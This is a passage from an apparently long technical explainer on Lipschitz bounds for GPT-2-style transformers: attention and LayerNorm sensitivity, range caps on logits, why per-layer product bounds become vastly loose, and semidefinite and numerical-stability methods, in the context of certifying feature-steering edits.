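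Emadi splits the effect of an input change into two pathways. In the value pathway the attention weights stay fixed and the values change. In the attention-weight pathway the values stay fixed and the weights change. For an attention unit with output matrix W_O, and with query, key and value matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V in each head, the local constant is at most

‖W_O‖ · Σ (‖W_V‖ + θ · 2R²‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖‖W_V‖/√d)

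where the sum runs over the heads. The factor 2 is there because a change in the input alters both queries and keys. The analysis assumes that these matrices have no biases, which GPT-2 does have.

The factor θ describes how sensitive the attention weights are. For a distribution p it is

θ(p) = 4 · max over S of p(S)(1 − p(S))

where S is any set of tokens and p(S) is its total weight. To see where this comes from, raise the scores of the tokens in S by a small δ and lower all the others by δ. The absolute changes in the weights then add up to 4p(S)(1 − p(S))δ. Emadi proves that no other change of scores by at most δ each does more, so θ is the exact sensitivity of softmax in this sense. It equals 1 when some set of tokens has exactly half the weight, and 0 when one token has all of it.

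A bound for a whole domain must cover every distribution, so it uses θ = 1. For one head with ‖W_O‖ = ‖W_V‖ = 1 and R²‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖/√d = 100, the bound is 1 + 2 × 100 = 201 at every sequence length.

For a known input, θ could make the local bound smaller, but θ rarely falls far below 1. If the largest weight is p₁, θ is at least 1 − p₁², and it is guaranteed to be below 1 only when one token has more than half the weight. For example, θ is 0.36 when the largest weight is 0.9.

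Emadi measured θ in three training runs of a GPT-2-style model with 774 million parameters. Finding the best set S is computationally hard, so the measurements use a fast method that gives a lower bound on θ. Over 2,000 training steps, attention became much more concentrated, with the average largest weight rising from 0.010 to 0.174, but the median of θ stayed at 0.995 or higher in every layer at every sampled checkpoint.

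Some distributions did become insensitive. In the middle layer, the 5th percentile of the estimates was between 0.26 and 0.58, depending on the run. But the bound uses the largest θ over all tokens in a head, so a few insensitive tokens do not reduce it. The runs covered only early training, and a fully trained model may have more near-one-hot attention.

When attention is spread out, θ is close to 1 but the softmax Jacobian's spectral norm is close to zero. For n equal weights, that norm is 1/n. The two numbers differ because they measure the size of a change differently. If half of the scores rise by δ and the other half fall by δ, the largest change in any score is δ, but the Euclidean length of the change is √n · δ. Each weight changes by δ/n, so the absolute changes add up to δ, but their Euclidean length is only δ/√n.

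### An edit at one token or at every token

The constants 5,500 and 201 are for different norms. The Euclidean constant limits the combined change in all the outputs, given the combined change in all the inputs, while the max-token constant limits the change in any one output, given the largest change in any one input. Emadi notes that converting between the two norms can increase the constant by a factor of up to √n, which is 32 here.

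The table applies both of them to the running example's edit of length 10, assuming for now that the edit reaches the head at full length. The limits are given as plain lengths, because converting to RMS sizes would divide inputs and outputs alike by √768.

| | Edit at one token | Same edit at all 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of edit | 10 | 320 |
| Max-token RMS norm of edit | 0.36 | 0.36 |
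| Limit on all outputs together, Castin and colleagues | 55,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Limit on all outputs together, Emadi | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| Limit on any one output, Castin and colleagues | 55,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Limit on any one output, Emadi | 2,010 | 2,010 |

For an edit at one token, the Euclidean constant gives a slightly tighter bound on all the outputs together. In every other case the max-token constant gives a tighter bound, and it is much tighter for edits at every token, which are common in steering experiments. The max-token norm also suits next-token prediction, because the model computes those logits from the last position alone.

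Even the smallest of these limits is useless for an edit of this size. With ‖V‖ = 1, each output is an average of vectors no longer than R, so no edit can move it by more than 2R. If R is 27.7, as in the randomly initialized GPT-2, this cap is 55 for one output and about 1,770 for all 1,024 outputs together. The constant of 201 gives a tighter limit than the single-output cap only for edits shorter than about 0.28.

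## What does LayerNorm do to the bound?

LayerNorm keeps attention's inputs in a bounded set. In a pre-LN transformer, this gives LayerNorm and attention together a finite Lipschitz constant that holds for every possible residual stream. But an edit passes through LayerNorm before attention, and LayerNorm can magnify a small edit by a factor of up to 316 in the running example. The factor is that large only for tokens whose coordinates are all nearly equal.

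### How LayerNorm bounds attention's input

In symbols, for a token's vector x with d coordinates and mean μ, LayerNorm computes

x̂ = (x − μ)/σ, with σ = √(variance + ε)

LN(x) = γ ⊙ x̂ + β

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, γ is the learned scale and β is a learned bias. The bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the running example can ignore it.

The normalized vector x̂ has squared length d · variance/(variance + ε), which is always below d. So x̂ is shorter than √d (27.7 in the running example), however long x is. Emadi shows that after applying the scale γ and bias β, the output's RMS size is at most max|γ| + max|β|, where max|·| is the largest absolute value of any coordinate.

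Castin and colleagues point out that this bounds attention's input under both placements of normalization. A pre-LN unit normalizes its own input, while a post-LN unit receives the output of the previous sublayer's LayerNorm. The first post-LN unit has no LayerNorm before it, so it needs a separate bound. In models without LayerNorm, the size of the stream has to be tracked through the whole network. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) does this for such models, bounding the activations at every depth before computing a Lipschitz bound.

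In a pre-LN model, LayerNorm comes between an edit to the stream and the attention unit, so the unit's input stays within the same bounds even if a feature is set to ten times its observed maximum. In a post-LN model, the attention unit receives the edited stream directly. An edit of length 10 can lengthen a token's vector from 27.7 to 37.7, which takes it outside the domain of the original bound. The larger part of Emadi's attention bound grows with the square of this length, so the constant in the earlier example rises from 201 to 371.

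### The slope is 1/σ

Tracing a small change to x through each step of LayerNorm gives its Jacobian. Subtracting the mean removes any part of the change that is the same in every coordinate. The effect of the rescaling step on the remaining part depends on that part's direction.

If a change to the input x is perpendicular to the centered vector x − μ, then σ stays the same to first order, and LayerNorm divides the change by σ. If the change points along the centered vector, the numerator and σ grow together and almost cancel, so LayerNorm multiplies the change by ε/σ² as well as dividing it by σ. At σ = 1, ε/σ² is 0.00001.

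In matrix form, the Jacobian is

J = (1/σ) · diag(γ) · (P − x̂x̂ᵀ/d)

where P subtracts the mean and diag(γ) multiplies each coordinate by its scale. The matrix in the last brackets has eigenvalue 0 for the constant direction, ε/σ² for the direction of x̂ and 1 for every direction perpendicular to both. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) derives the middle eigenvalue, and *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that the Jacobian's norm is exactly 1/σ when the scale is 1. With other scales it is at most max|γ|/σ.

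LayerNorm therefore shrinks small edits to tokens with σ above 1 and can stretch them when σ is below 1. The zero eigenvalue also means that adding a feature whose direction has the same value in all 768 coordinates has no effect on GPT-2's logits at any strength, because every unit and the unembedding read the stream through a LayerNorm.

### What ε does

Since σ is at least √ε, the global constant is at most

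max|γ| / √ε

In the running example, this slope is 1/√0.00001, or about 316. LayerNorm reaches it at any vector whose coordinates are all equal, where the variance is zero. If the stream starts at such a vector, a zero-mean edit of length 0.088 moves the output by 19.6, or 224 times the length of the edit.

LayerNorm has no finite Lipschitz constant if ε = 0. *Placing Degree Scales After LayerNorm* (2026) shows that multiplying the input x by any positive number then leaves the output unchanged. Dividing two vectors with different outputs by 1,000 therefore brings the inputs 1,000 times closer together without moving the outputs, so the ratio of output distance to input distance rises by a factor of 1,000. Repeating the division makes this ratio as large as desired.

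When ε is above zero, multiplying x by a number a has the same effect as dividing ε by a², so a model with larger activations behaves more like one without ε. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) concludes that LayerNorm with ε is Lipschitz, but with a very large constant because ε is usually so small.

Raising ε to 0.01 would reduce the constant to 10, but it would also change the outputs for tokens with small σ, which a trained model's weights do not expect. (A replacement called CenterNorm avoids the problem by leaving out the division.)

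The constant of 316 matters only for edits shorter than about 0.175. For longer edits, 316 times the edit's length exceeds 2√d ≈ 55.4, and any two normalized vectors are closer together than that. The running example's edit has length 10, and LayerNorm can magnify an edit of that length by at most about 5.5. It comes very close to this limit when the edit reverses a centered vector of length 5.

### LayerNorm and attention can be steep at the same input

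For the attention head with a constant of 201, the composition rule gives a constant of at most 316 × 201 ≈ 64,000 for LayerNorm and attention together. The true constant may not be far lower. The product assumes that both functions are steepest at the same input, and both can be close to their steepest at the same input.

The earlier proof that attention has no global Lipschitz constant used one token at zero and the others far apart. LayerNorm outputs zero exactly when a token's coordinates are all equal, and its slope there is 316. Suppose the three normalized tokens are 0, Ru and −Ru, where u is a unit vector with zero mean and R is 27.7, and the head's score matrix multiplies u by 100/R². A small change to the first token then moves the first output 67 times as far as the normalized token, and about 21,000 times as far as the token's vector in the residual stream. The Lipschitz constant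 of LayerNorm followed by attention is therefore between 21,000 and 64,000 for weights of this size.

This is still better than having no constant. An MLP with the usual activation functions also has a global constant, so the composition rule now gives one for the whole network. *Interleaved Resampling and Refitting* (2026) proves that the Jacobian of a pre-norm transformer with ε above zero has a bound that depends only on the weights and the architecture. A single K therefore satisfies the target inequality for all prompts and edits, though it may be enormous.

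In the steep region, σ is close to its minimum. For σ to be within a factor of √2 of that minimum, the centered vector's length must be at most 0.088. An ordinary token's centered vector may never be that short, but a global Lipschitz constant has to cover this case.

### RMSNorm

Many recent language models use RMSNorm, which leaves out LayerNorm's mean subtraction and bias. It divides x by r = √(m + ε), where m is the average of the squared coordinates of x, and multiplies the result by a learned scale.

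*ROAD* (2026), which trains image generators against a transformer that scores their output, derives the Jacobian of RMSNorm. It has the same form as LayerNorm's, with r in place of σ and no projection P. The global Lipschitz constant is again the largest absolute scale divided by √ε, and the output's norm is at most √d times the largest absolute scale.

The mean square equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so r is never smaller than σ. With a scale of 1, RMSNorm is therefore never steeper than LayerNorm at the same vector. It reaches its maximum slope only at the zero vector, while LayerNorm does so at every vector with equal coordinates. But unlike LayerNorm, RMSNorm keeps the component along the constant direction, so a feature along that direction can affect the output.

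If ε is negligible, RMSNorm followed by attention is the same as projecting each token onto the unit sphere and then applying attention with rescaled query, key and value matrices. Castin and colleagues use this to apply their attention bounds with R = 1.

### Why some papers give a much larger constant

Kim and colleagues give a LayerNorm bound of

max|γ| · (d² − 2) / (d√ε)

which is about 243,000 in the running example instead of 316. The difference is almost exactly a factor of d. Their bound is for the ∞-norm, so it limits the Jacobian's largest row sum of absolute values. In their proof, the mean subtraction contributes less than 2 to this sum. The rest comes from a crude bound of d − 2 on the term x̂x̂ᵀ/d.

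Kim and colleagues call their bound loose. The absolute values in a row of d numbers add up to at most √d times the row's Euclidean length, and no row of a matrix is longer than the matrix's spectral norm. LayerNorm's constant in the ∞-norm is therefore at most √d · max|γ|/√ε, or about 8,800, so their bound is at least 27 times too large even in the ∞-norm, the norm they use.

*Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) repeats the derivation and rounds the result up to d · max|γ|/√ε. A Euclidean bound that uses this number is valid but 768 times larger than necessary.

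*Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning* has a larger constant for a different reason. It adds ε to the squared length of the centered vector, whereas GPT-2 adds it to the variance, which is d times smaller. For the same ε, this makes the function itself √d times steeper near vectors whose entries are all equal. The constant is again about 8,800, but here it is tight.

### Bounds for a whole block

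Emadi combines the constants of LayerNorm, attention and the MLP into a bound for a whole block. With L_LN, L_A and L_M for these three constants, the bounds in the max-token RMS norm are

pre-LN: (1 + L_LN · L_A)(1 + L_LN · L_M)

post-LN: L_LN² · (1 + L_A)(1 + L_M)

LayerNorm acts on each token separately, so its constant is the same for a whole sequence as for one token, and neither bound grows with sequence length. The post-LN bound assumes the block's input came from a LayerNorm. An edited stream violates this assumption, so the attention constant must first be recalculated for a larger domain, as above.

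With L_LN = 316, L_A = 201 and an MLP constant of 1, the pre-LN bound is about 20 million and the post-LN bound is about 40 million. If LayerNorm's slope were 1 everywhere, both would be 404. Nearly all of the excess over 404 comes from tokens whose vectors have almost equal entries.

In *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus*, Ram, Clarkson and colleagues (2025) derive a post-LN bound of the same form to analyze how quickly models train. They use Euclidean lengths but cite Kim and colleagues for the value of LayerNorm's constant. The block's bound depends on the square of that constant, so using the published ∞-norm value would make the bound about 590,000 times larger than necessary.

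*ROAD* shows that limiting the bound's growth with depth may not be enough. At the start of training, it divides each unit's contribution by the number of blocks, which keeps the bound for the whole stack below a constant that doesn't depend on depth. However, this constant is exponential in 1/√ε and exceeds 10²⁹⁰ when ε is 0.00001 and the scale is 1.

LayerNorm placement also affects how the edit itself propagates. Emadi expands the Jacobian of many pre-LN sublayers into an identity term, which carries the edit forward unchanged, plus terms that involve the units. In the post-LN expansion, every term contains the LayerNorm Jacobians. The term that bypasses all the attention units shrinks geometrically with depth if max|γ|/σ stays below a fixed number less than 1 at every token and layer. Emadi didn't test whether trained models satisfy this condition.

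The identity term doesn't guarantee that an edit survives in a pre-LN model, because the units' contributions can cancel it. Emadi gives the example of a stream with one coordinate, where the units alternately add and subtract a fixed fraction of its current value. If the fraction is one half, an edit shrinks to about 3 percent of its original size after 24 sublayers.

### A limit on what each sublayer can add

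LayerNorm also provides a range cap that helps with larger edits. Suppose that a unit's output at any token has length at most M. An edit can change this output by no more than 2M, so for a pre-LN sublayer

change after the sublayer ≤ change before it + 2M

The change is measured at one token. The sublayer adds at most a fixed amount to it, while a Lipschitz bound would multiply it.

For a single-head attention unit whose value and output matrices have norm 1, 2M is 55.4, the earlier cap on a single output. The same limit applies to an MLP with a Lipschitz constant of 1, because its normalized inputs are at most 55.4 apart. After one such block, the running edit has changed the stream at any token by at most 10 + 2 × 55.4 ≈ 121, while the corresponding Lipschitz bound is about 200 million. After all 24 sublayers, the range cap is about 1,340.

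Trained units may have larger outputs. If the twelve heads of an attention unit each have matrices of norm 1, adding their individual limits gives 665 instead of 55.4. The range cap is also useless for tiny edits, because it adds 55.4 to the bound however small the edit is. The Lipschitz bound can be lower for such edits, and one can use the smaller of the two bounds at each sublayer.

### A limit on the logits

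The final LayerNorm limits the logits directly. If w is the unembedding row for some token, that token's logit is

w · LN(x) = (γ ⊙ w) · x̂ + w · β

The second term is the same before and after the edit. The first is at most √d‖γ ⊙ w‖ in absolute value, because x̂ is never longer than √d. Therefore

change in one logit ≤ 2√d · ‖γ ⊙ w‖

In the running example, this bound is about 55 if ‖γ ⊙ w‖ = 1. It holds for every prompt and for an edit of any size at any depth, and requires no information about the attention units or MLPs. Subtracting the mean from γ ⊙ w first can tighten the bound slightly, since the coordinates of x̂ always add up to zero.

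Because of this range cap, the effect of very strong steering must also level off. As an edit at the last token grows, the units' bounded outputs become negligible compared with it, and the logits approach the values that the final LayerNorm and unembedding would give for the feature's direction alone.

For an edit of length 10, a limit of 55 on the change in a single logit is equivalent to K = 5.5. This is much tighter than the Lipschitz bounds above, but it cannot show that the leading token will keep its lead. For two tokens with rows w₁ and w₂, the logit difference can change by up to 2√d‖γ ⊙ (w₁ − w₂)‖. If β is zero, the difference is never more than half of that, so the possible change is always at least twice the lead.

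A useful certificate therefore has to take the size of the edit into account.

### A floor on σ for one edit

For a known token and edit, the global minimum of σ can be replaced by a much higher one. The quantity σ√d is the length of the centered vector with one extra coordinate, √(dε), appended to it. An edit leaves the extra coordinate alone, and it can't change the length of a vector by more than its own length. Hence

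σ anywhere along the edit ≥ σ before the edit − (edit length)/√d

For the running edit, the last term is 10/27.7 = 0.36. If the token starts at σ = 1, then σ stays above 0.64 and LayerNorm's slope stays below 1.57, so the normalized copy that reaches the first attention unit moves by at most 15.7. With the global constant, the limit would be 3,160.

The limit of 15.7 is still too high, because σ falls fastest when the edit points directly against the centered vector, and changes along that line barely affect LayerNorm's output. The output changes mainly when the edit turns the vector. When σ = 1, the centered vector has length 27.7, so an edit of length 10 can turn it by at most 21 degrees, which moves the normalized vector by at most 10.2. The table gives both limits for several starting values of σ, replacing a limit with the range cap of 55.4 where the cap is lower.

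| σ before the edit | Lowest possible σ | Steepest slope | Limit from slope | Limit from angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 316 | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 7.2 | 55.4 | 22 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 1.57 | 15.7 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 0.38 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 9.64 | 0.104 | 1.04 | 1.0 |

The same edit can therefore have very different effects on two tokens. At σ = 10, LayerNorm reduces the edit to a tenth of its length. At σ = 0.1, the edit is longer than the centered vector and can reverse that vector's direction. If the edit is applied to several tokens, the token with the smallest σ determines the guarantee for all of them.

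Changing σ also affects unedited features. Suppose the removed feature has zero mean and is perpendicular to the rest of the centered vector. Removing it lowers σ from 1 to 0.93, so every other feature reaches the attention unit about 7 percent stronger. If the removed feature made up nearly all of the centered vector, LayerNorm would greatly amplify whatever remained, including the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

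The floor is hard to maintain after the first sublayer. With the range cap of 55.4, the change at the edited token can be as large as 65.4 at the second LayerNorm. The floor there is above √ε only if σ was more than 65.4/27.7 ≈ 2.4 before the edit. Each further sublayer raises this requirement by 2, so σ at the final LayerNorm would have to be above 48.

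## How loose does the product of layer bounds become?

A bound that holds for every prompt must use the steepest LayerNorm slope at every sublayer. In the running example, multiplying the resulting constants gives a K of about 3 × 10⁶² for a single logit. The range cap from the final LayerNorm, which needs no Lipschitz constant, limits the change in that logit to about 55.

### One factor for each sublayer

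A pre-LN sublayer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + L, where the 1 comes from the identity path and L is the constant of LayerNorm times that of the attention unit or MLP. Applying this residual rule to the whole stack gives

change in stream ≤ (1 + L₁)(1 + L₂) … (1 + L₂₄) · ‖edit‖

No factor can be smaller than 1, even if the unit has almost no effect. The residual rule therefore can't prove that an edit shrinks as it passes through the network. The running example needs K below 0.35, so all the reduction would have to come from the final LayerNorm and the unembedding.

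Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum with one term for each route through the network. Luo and colleagues prove a general version of this for any network whose graph has no loops, where the bound is the product of the constants along each route from input to output, summed over all routes. With 24 residual sublayers there are 2²⁴ routes, because a route can enter or skip each sublayer.

Suppose every attention unit and every MLP in the running example has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the logit's unembedding row has length 1. The table shows the resulting bound for two LayerNorm slopes.

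| | LayerNorm slope 316 | LayerNorm slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for one sublayer | 317 | 2 |
| Factor for all 24 sublayers | 10⁶⁰ | 17 million |
| K for one logit, with the final LayerNorm | 3 × 10⁶² | 17 million |
| Limit on the logit for an edit of length 10 | 3 × 10⁶³ | 170 million |

Only the left column is a global guarantee. The bounds in the right column hold only if σ is at least 1 at every LayerNorm, for the original stream, the edited stream and every point on the line segment between them.

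Both columns use an optimistic constant of 1 for attention. With the constant of 201 from the earlier example, the 24 sublayers contribute a factor of about 5 × 10⁸⁷ at slope 316 and 2 × 10³¹ at slope 1.

### Comparison with the range caps

The range cap on the stream grows by 55.4 per sublayer and reaches about 1,340 after all 24. The cap on the logit is about 55. Even with a slope of 1 everywhere, the product bound is three million times looser than that.

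With slope 1, taking the smaller of the two limits at each sublayer lowers the limit on the stream only from about 1,340 to about 1,240. Doubling gives the smaller limit for the first three sublayers, which raise the limit on the change from 10 to 80. After that, adding 55.4 gives the smaller limit.

The product bound is tighter than the logit cap only for very short edits. At slope 1, the edit must be shorter than about 0.000003, and at slope 316, shorter than 2 × 10⁻⁶¹.

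The product bound is also tighter for late edits. An edit of length 10 just before the last block passes through two sublayers, and if each has slope 1, the logit can change by at most 40. For an edit one block earlier, the limit is 160, which is already worse than the cap.

### A network that reaches the bound

Some networks are this sensitive, so the composition rule itself does not cause the looseness. With a one-token prompt, every head puts all its weight on that token. If the value and output matrices are chosen so that each attention unit returns exactly the normalized vector it receives, and the MLPs do the same, then every unit has a constant of 1, as assumed.

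LayerNorm is steepest when all the stream's coordinates are equal. At that point it outputs zero and the units add nothing, so the stream reaches the next LayerNorm unchanged, again at the steepest point. A tiny zero-mean change grows by a factor of 317 at each of the 24 sublayers and by 316 at the final LayerNorm. The local constant at this input equals the product bound, so no proof that uses only the constants of the separate maps can give a smaller bound.

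The same network as a whole has a local constant of 1 on an ordinary token, where σ starts at 1. Each unit adds a vector of RMS size 1 in the direction of the centered stream, so σ is 1 at the first LayerNorm, 2 at the second and 25 at the final one. A small change perpendicular to the centered vector grows by a factor of 1 + 1/1, then 1 + 1/2, and so on up to 1 + 1/24. These factors multiply to 25, and the final LayerNorm cancels that growth by dividing by 25.

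Lengthening the centered vector doesn't change its direction, so apart from the tiny ε, the 24 sublayers and the final LayerNorm together compute a single LayerNorm. At σ = 1, the angle limit for a single LayerNorm therefore applies to the logit too, and an edit of length 10 can move it by at most 10.2, while the product bound for the same edit is 3 × 10⁶³.

The largest source of looseness is the assumption that σ is at its minimum. Replacing a slope of 316 with a slope of 1 removes about 53 of the 60 orders of magnitude that the sublayers contribute. But justifying the smaller slope requires a proof that σ stays large at every depth, which the weight norms alone don't provide.

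### Directions that do not line up

Even when σ is controlled, the product bound assumes that each unit amplifies exactly the direction that earlier units amplified most. Two small matrices show what happens when the directions differ.

```
A = | 1  0 |        B = | 0  0 |
    | 0  0 |            | 0  1 |
```

Suppose a residual stream has two coordinates. One sublayer, including its residual connection, doubles the first coordinate, and the next doubles the second. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product bound is 4. Together they double the length of every vector, so the true constant is 2. In a stream of width 768, 24 sublayers could each double a different coordinate. The product bound would then be 2^24, or about 17 million, but the true constant would still be 2.

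The error comes from the routes that pass through more than one unit. In the example, the route through both A and B contributes nothing, because BA = 0, but the product bound counts it as 1. In the running example with slope 1, the bound counts 1 for the identity route, 24 for the routes through a single unit, and 16,777,191 for the routes through two or more units. If consecutive units never amplified one another's outputs, the routes through two or more units would contribute nothing and the constant would be at most 25.

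Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, estimate how much misalignment between layers loosens the product bound in fully connected networks without residual connections. The bound is exact only if each activation layer maps one weight matrix's most-stretched output direction onto the input direction that the next matrix stretches most. To align these directions, an activation such as ReLU can only keep some coordinates and zero out others.

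If the two directions are independent random unit vectors in a high-dimensional space, about half of their coordinate-by-coordinate products are positive. Keeping only those coordinates maximizes the overlap, which is then 1/π of perfect alignment. If each matrix also has one singular value far above the rest, the bound is therefore too large by a factor of about π per activation layer. For five matrices and four activation layers, the factor is π⁴, or about 97.

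Scaman and Virmaux describe this as the best improvement one can hope for. Real matrices often have several large singular values, and training may align their directions. In a transformer, the identity path also keeps an edit's direction intact, so misalignment reduces only the units' contributions.

### Inputs that cannot occur together

The product bound also takes each layer's worst case separately, although the first layer's output determines the second layer's input. Suppose the first function triples positive numbers and leaves negative ones unchanged, while the second triples negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 3, so the product bound is 9. But only one of the functions triples any given number, so the composition is 3x, which has a constant of 3.

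In the same way, one LayerNorm in a trained transformer may be steep at a token while the next is not, because the unit between them has added a large vector. The network with identity units reached the product bound only because its units added nothing at the critical input. There is no reason to expect trained weights to have this property in all 24 sublayers at once.

### Signs and changes of norm

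The product bound does not account for the sign of what a unit adds. In Emadi's one-dimensional chain, units alternately add and subtract half of the stream's current value, which shrinks an edit to 3 percent of its length over 24 sublayers. The residual rule gives each sublayer a factor of 1.5, so the product bound is about 17,000, which is too large by a factor of 3¹², or 531,441.

Switching between norms can loosen the bound further. At 1,024 tokens, converting from the max-token RMS norm to Euclidean length separately for each of the twelve attention units would multiply the bound by 32¹², or about 10¹⁸. Staying in the max-token norm and converting once at the end multiplies it by at most 32.

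Width also loosens the bound when a proof converts between norms. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) gives the general conversion factors between p-norms, which are powers of the dimension. Between Euclidean length and the largest coordinate, the factor is up to √768 ≈ 27.7 for one token. This part of the looseness is avoidable because it comes from the proof, not the network.

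### Why not compute the exact constant?

For a ReLU network, the Jacobian depends on which neurons are active. Its exact Lipschitz constant is the Jacobian's largest spectral norm over all activation patterns that some input can produce. An MLP as wide as GPT-2's has 3,072 hidden neurons and up to 2³⁰⁷² patterns.

Scaman and Virmaux prove that deciding whether a network's Lipschitz constant is below a given number is NP-hard, even for a network with two weight matrices and one ReLU layer. No efficient algorithm can therefore compute the constant for every network unless P = NP. Their proof reduces a known hard problem, minimizing a concave quadratic function over a cube, to this one. Luo and colleagues cite a result that also rules out efficient approximation, under a standard assumption about how long hard problems take to solve.

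Scaman and Virmaux's method, SeqLip, keeps the problem manageable by splitting the network into pairs of neighboring layers and searching each pair for the worst activation pattern. It can check every pattern for layers of up to about 20 neurons. For wider layers it uses a greedy search, whose error was at most 1 percent wherever they could compute the exact optimum. But as Fazlyab and colleagues point out, a search that misses the worst pattern gives too low a number, so the greedy version can't certify an upper bound.

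### Semidefinite bounds

Fazlyab and colleagues introduced a method called LipSDP that gives a true upper bound and takes account of misalignment. Consider two inputs to a network W₂ · ReLU(W₁x). Let aᵢ be the difference between the two inputs to neuron i, and bᵢ the difference between its outputs. The slope of ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so bᵢ has the same sign as aᵢ and is no larger. Hence

bᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≥ 0

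Now choose a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron and look for a number ρ such that

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖W₂b‖² ≥ 2 Σ λᵢbᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

for all Δx and b, where a = W₁Δx. The right-hand side is never negative for differences that the network can produce, so the output changes by at most √ρ times the length of Δx.

The inequality holds exactly when a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The entries of this matrix are linear in ρ and the λᵢ, so semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization, can find the smallest ρ.

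The method is exact for the toy network in the first section, where W₁ multiplies the two coordinates by 4 and 1, and W₂ multiplies them by 1 and 2. Setting λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 4 satisfies the inequality with ρ = 16, which proves a Lipschitz bound of 4, while the product bound is 8. The bound is tighter because both weight matrices appear in one inequality, which accounts for how much W₂ stretches each direction that W₁ has stretched.

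The computation required grows quickly with network size. For one MLP of GPT-2's shape, the matrix has 3,840 rows, one for each input coordinate and each hidden neuron, and deeper networks need larger matrices. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits the large condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which speeds up the computation without loosening the bound. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods of this family as much less scalable than multiplying norms.

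Faster solvers would not be enough to extend LipSDP to transformers, because it relies on activation functions whose slopes stay in a fixed range, and the slope of an attention score does not. LipSDP could tighten the constant of each MLP, but it would need new inequalities for attention and LayerNorm, which contribute most of the product bound in the running example.

### A bound for a pretrained language model

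Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, carry a bound of this kind through a whole transformer and evaluate its ingredients on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. They study rounding errors. A computer stores each number with limited precision, so every operation changes the stream slightly, and later sublayers can amplify the change. Their recursion is the residual rule with an extra term for newly made errors:

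error after sublayer m ≤ Λₘ · (error before it) + new error

The factor Λₘ again has the form 1 + L. Budzinskiy and colleagues avoid LayerNorm's global constant by assuming that the shortest token vector in the stream after m sublayers has length at least c·mᵘ, where c is positive and u lies between 0 and 1. Their analysis uses RMSNorm, which is less steep for longer vectors, so the unit's part of Λₘ shrinks in proportion to 1/mᵘ.

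The table covers the running example, with units of constant 1 and a LayerNorm slope of 1/mᵘ at sublayer m. The product of layer bounds depends very strongly on the exponent u.

| Growth of the stream | Slope at sublayer m | Factor for 24 sublayers |
|---|---|---|
| None (u = 0) | 1 | 17 million |
| Square root of depth (u = 0.5) | 1/√m | 1,140 |
| Linear in depth (u = 1) | 1/m | 25 |

Budzinskiy and colleagues describe square-root growth as typical early in training. Linear growth occurs only if the units keep adding to the stream in the same direction, as in the network with identity units.

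Rounding shows how much such a reduction can matter. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds a number by at most 2⁻²⁴ of its size, so rounding a vector of length 27.7 moves it by at most 0.0000017. A factor of 2²⁴ would allow this error to grow to 27.7, the length of the vector itself, while the factor of 1,140 limits it to 0.002.

The analysis also explains why smaller weights may not help. Dividing every unit's output matrix by 10 reduces the units' constants by a factor of 10. But if the stream's norm also falls by the same factor, normalization becomes 10 times steeper, and the two effects cancel. Budzinskiy and colleagues conclude that such scaling doesn't change the relative error unless it changes how the stream grows with depth.

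Budzinskiy and colleagues tested the bound on GPT-2 XL with both pretrained and random weights, using 100 texts of 1,024 tokens. They measured the actual error by comparing the usual 32-bit computation with a 64-bit one. The weight norms in the bound were large for both models, and 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude larger for the pretrained one. Pretrained models often have one coordinate far larger than the others, so a refined version of the bound can use only the matching column of each weight matrix. Budzinskiy and colleagues still call the bound "practically vacuous".

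The bound's predictions about growth were more useful. With random weights, the error grew more slowly than exponentially with depth, as predicted, but with a smaller exponent than in the bound. When they multiplied the units' output matrices by a constant, the absolute error grew in proportion and the relative error kept its pattern. With pretrained weights, the bound predicted polynomial growth, but the measured error grew exponentially at a slow rate. They suggest this is because the size of trained weights varies with depth, while the theorem assumes identical blocks.

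Other calculations for trained language models give similarly extreme bounds, including 10²⁶⁴ in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*. A bound that large can still help an engineer see which quantities make errors grow, but certifying a feature edit requires a small bound.

Rounding errors are also an easier case than feature edits. Budzinskiy and colleagues drop terms proportional to the square of the error, which is reasonable for changes of around one part in ten million. The running example's edit is far too large for this approximation, because the LayerNorm slope and the attention weights can change substantially along it.

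## How much do feature directions change outputs when measured?

Small edits to GPT-2's residual stream usually have little effect on its predictions, but beyond a certain size the predictions change quickly. The measured ratio of output change to edit length is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so it cannot certify that a proposed upper bound K is valid. It does limit how small K can be. For example, if an edit of length 10 moves the logits by 20, K must be at least 2.

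A single measurement can also rule out a useful certificate. The running example needs K below 0.35, which is impossible if some edit of length 10 overturns a lead of 5 logits on even one prompt.

Small measured ratios prove much less, because most experiments report a mean or median over many prompts, which can be far below the largest ratio in the same data. The measured ratio also depends on the step size. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) compares perturbations of size 0.1 and 10⁻¹⁰ in a language model. At 0.1, growth through the layers broadly followed the singular values of the Jacobian, as calculus predicts. At 10⁻¹⁰, rounding errors hid this pattern, and even a random direction grew by a very large factor. A ratio measured with such a small step reflects rounding error, so it isn't a reliable lower bound on the exact function's Lipschitz constant.

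### From KL divergence to logits

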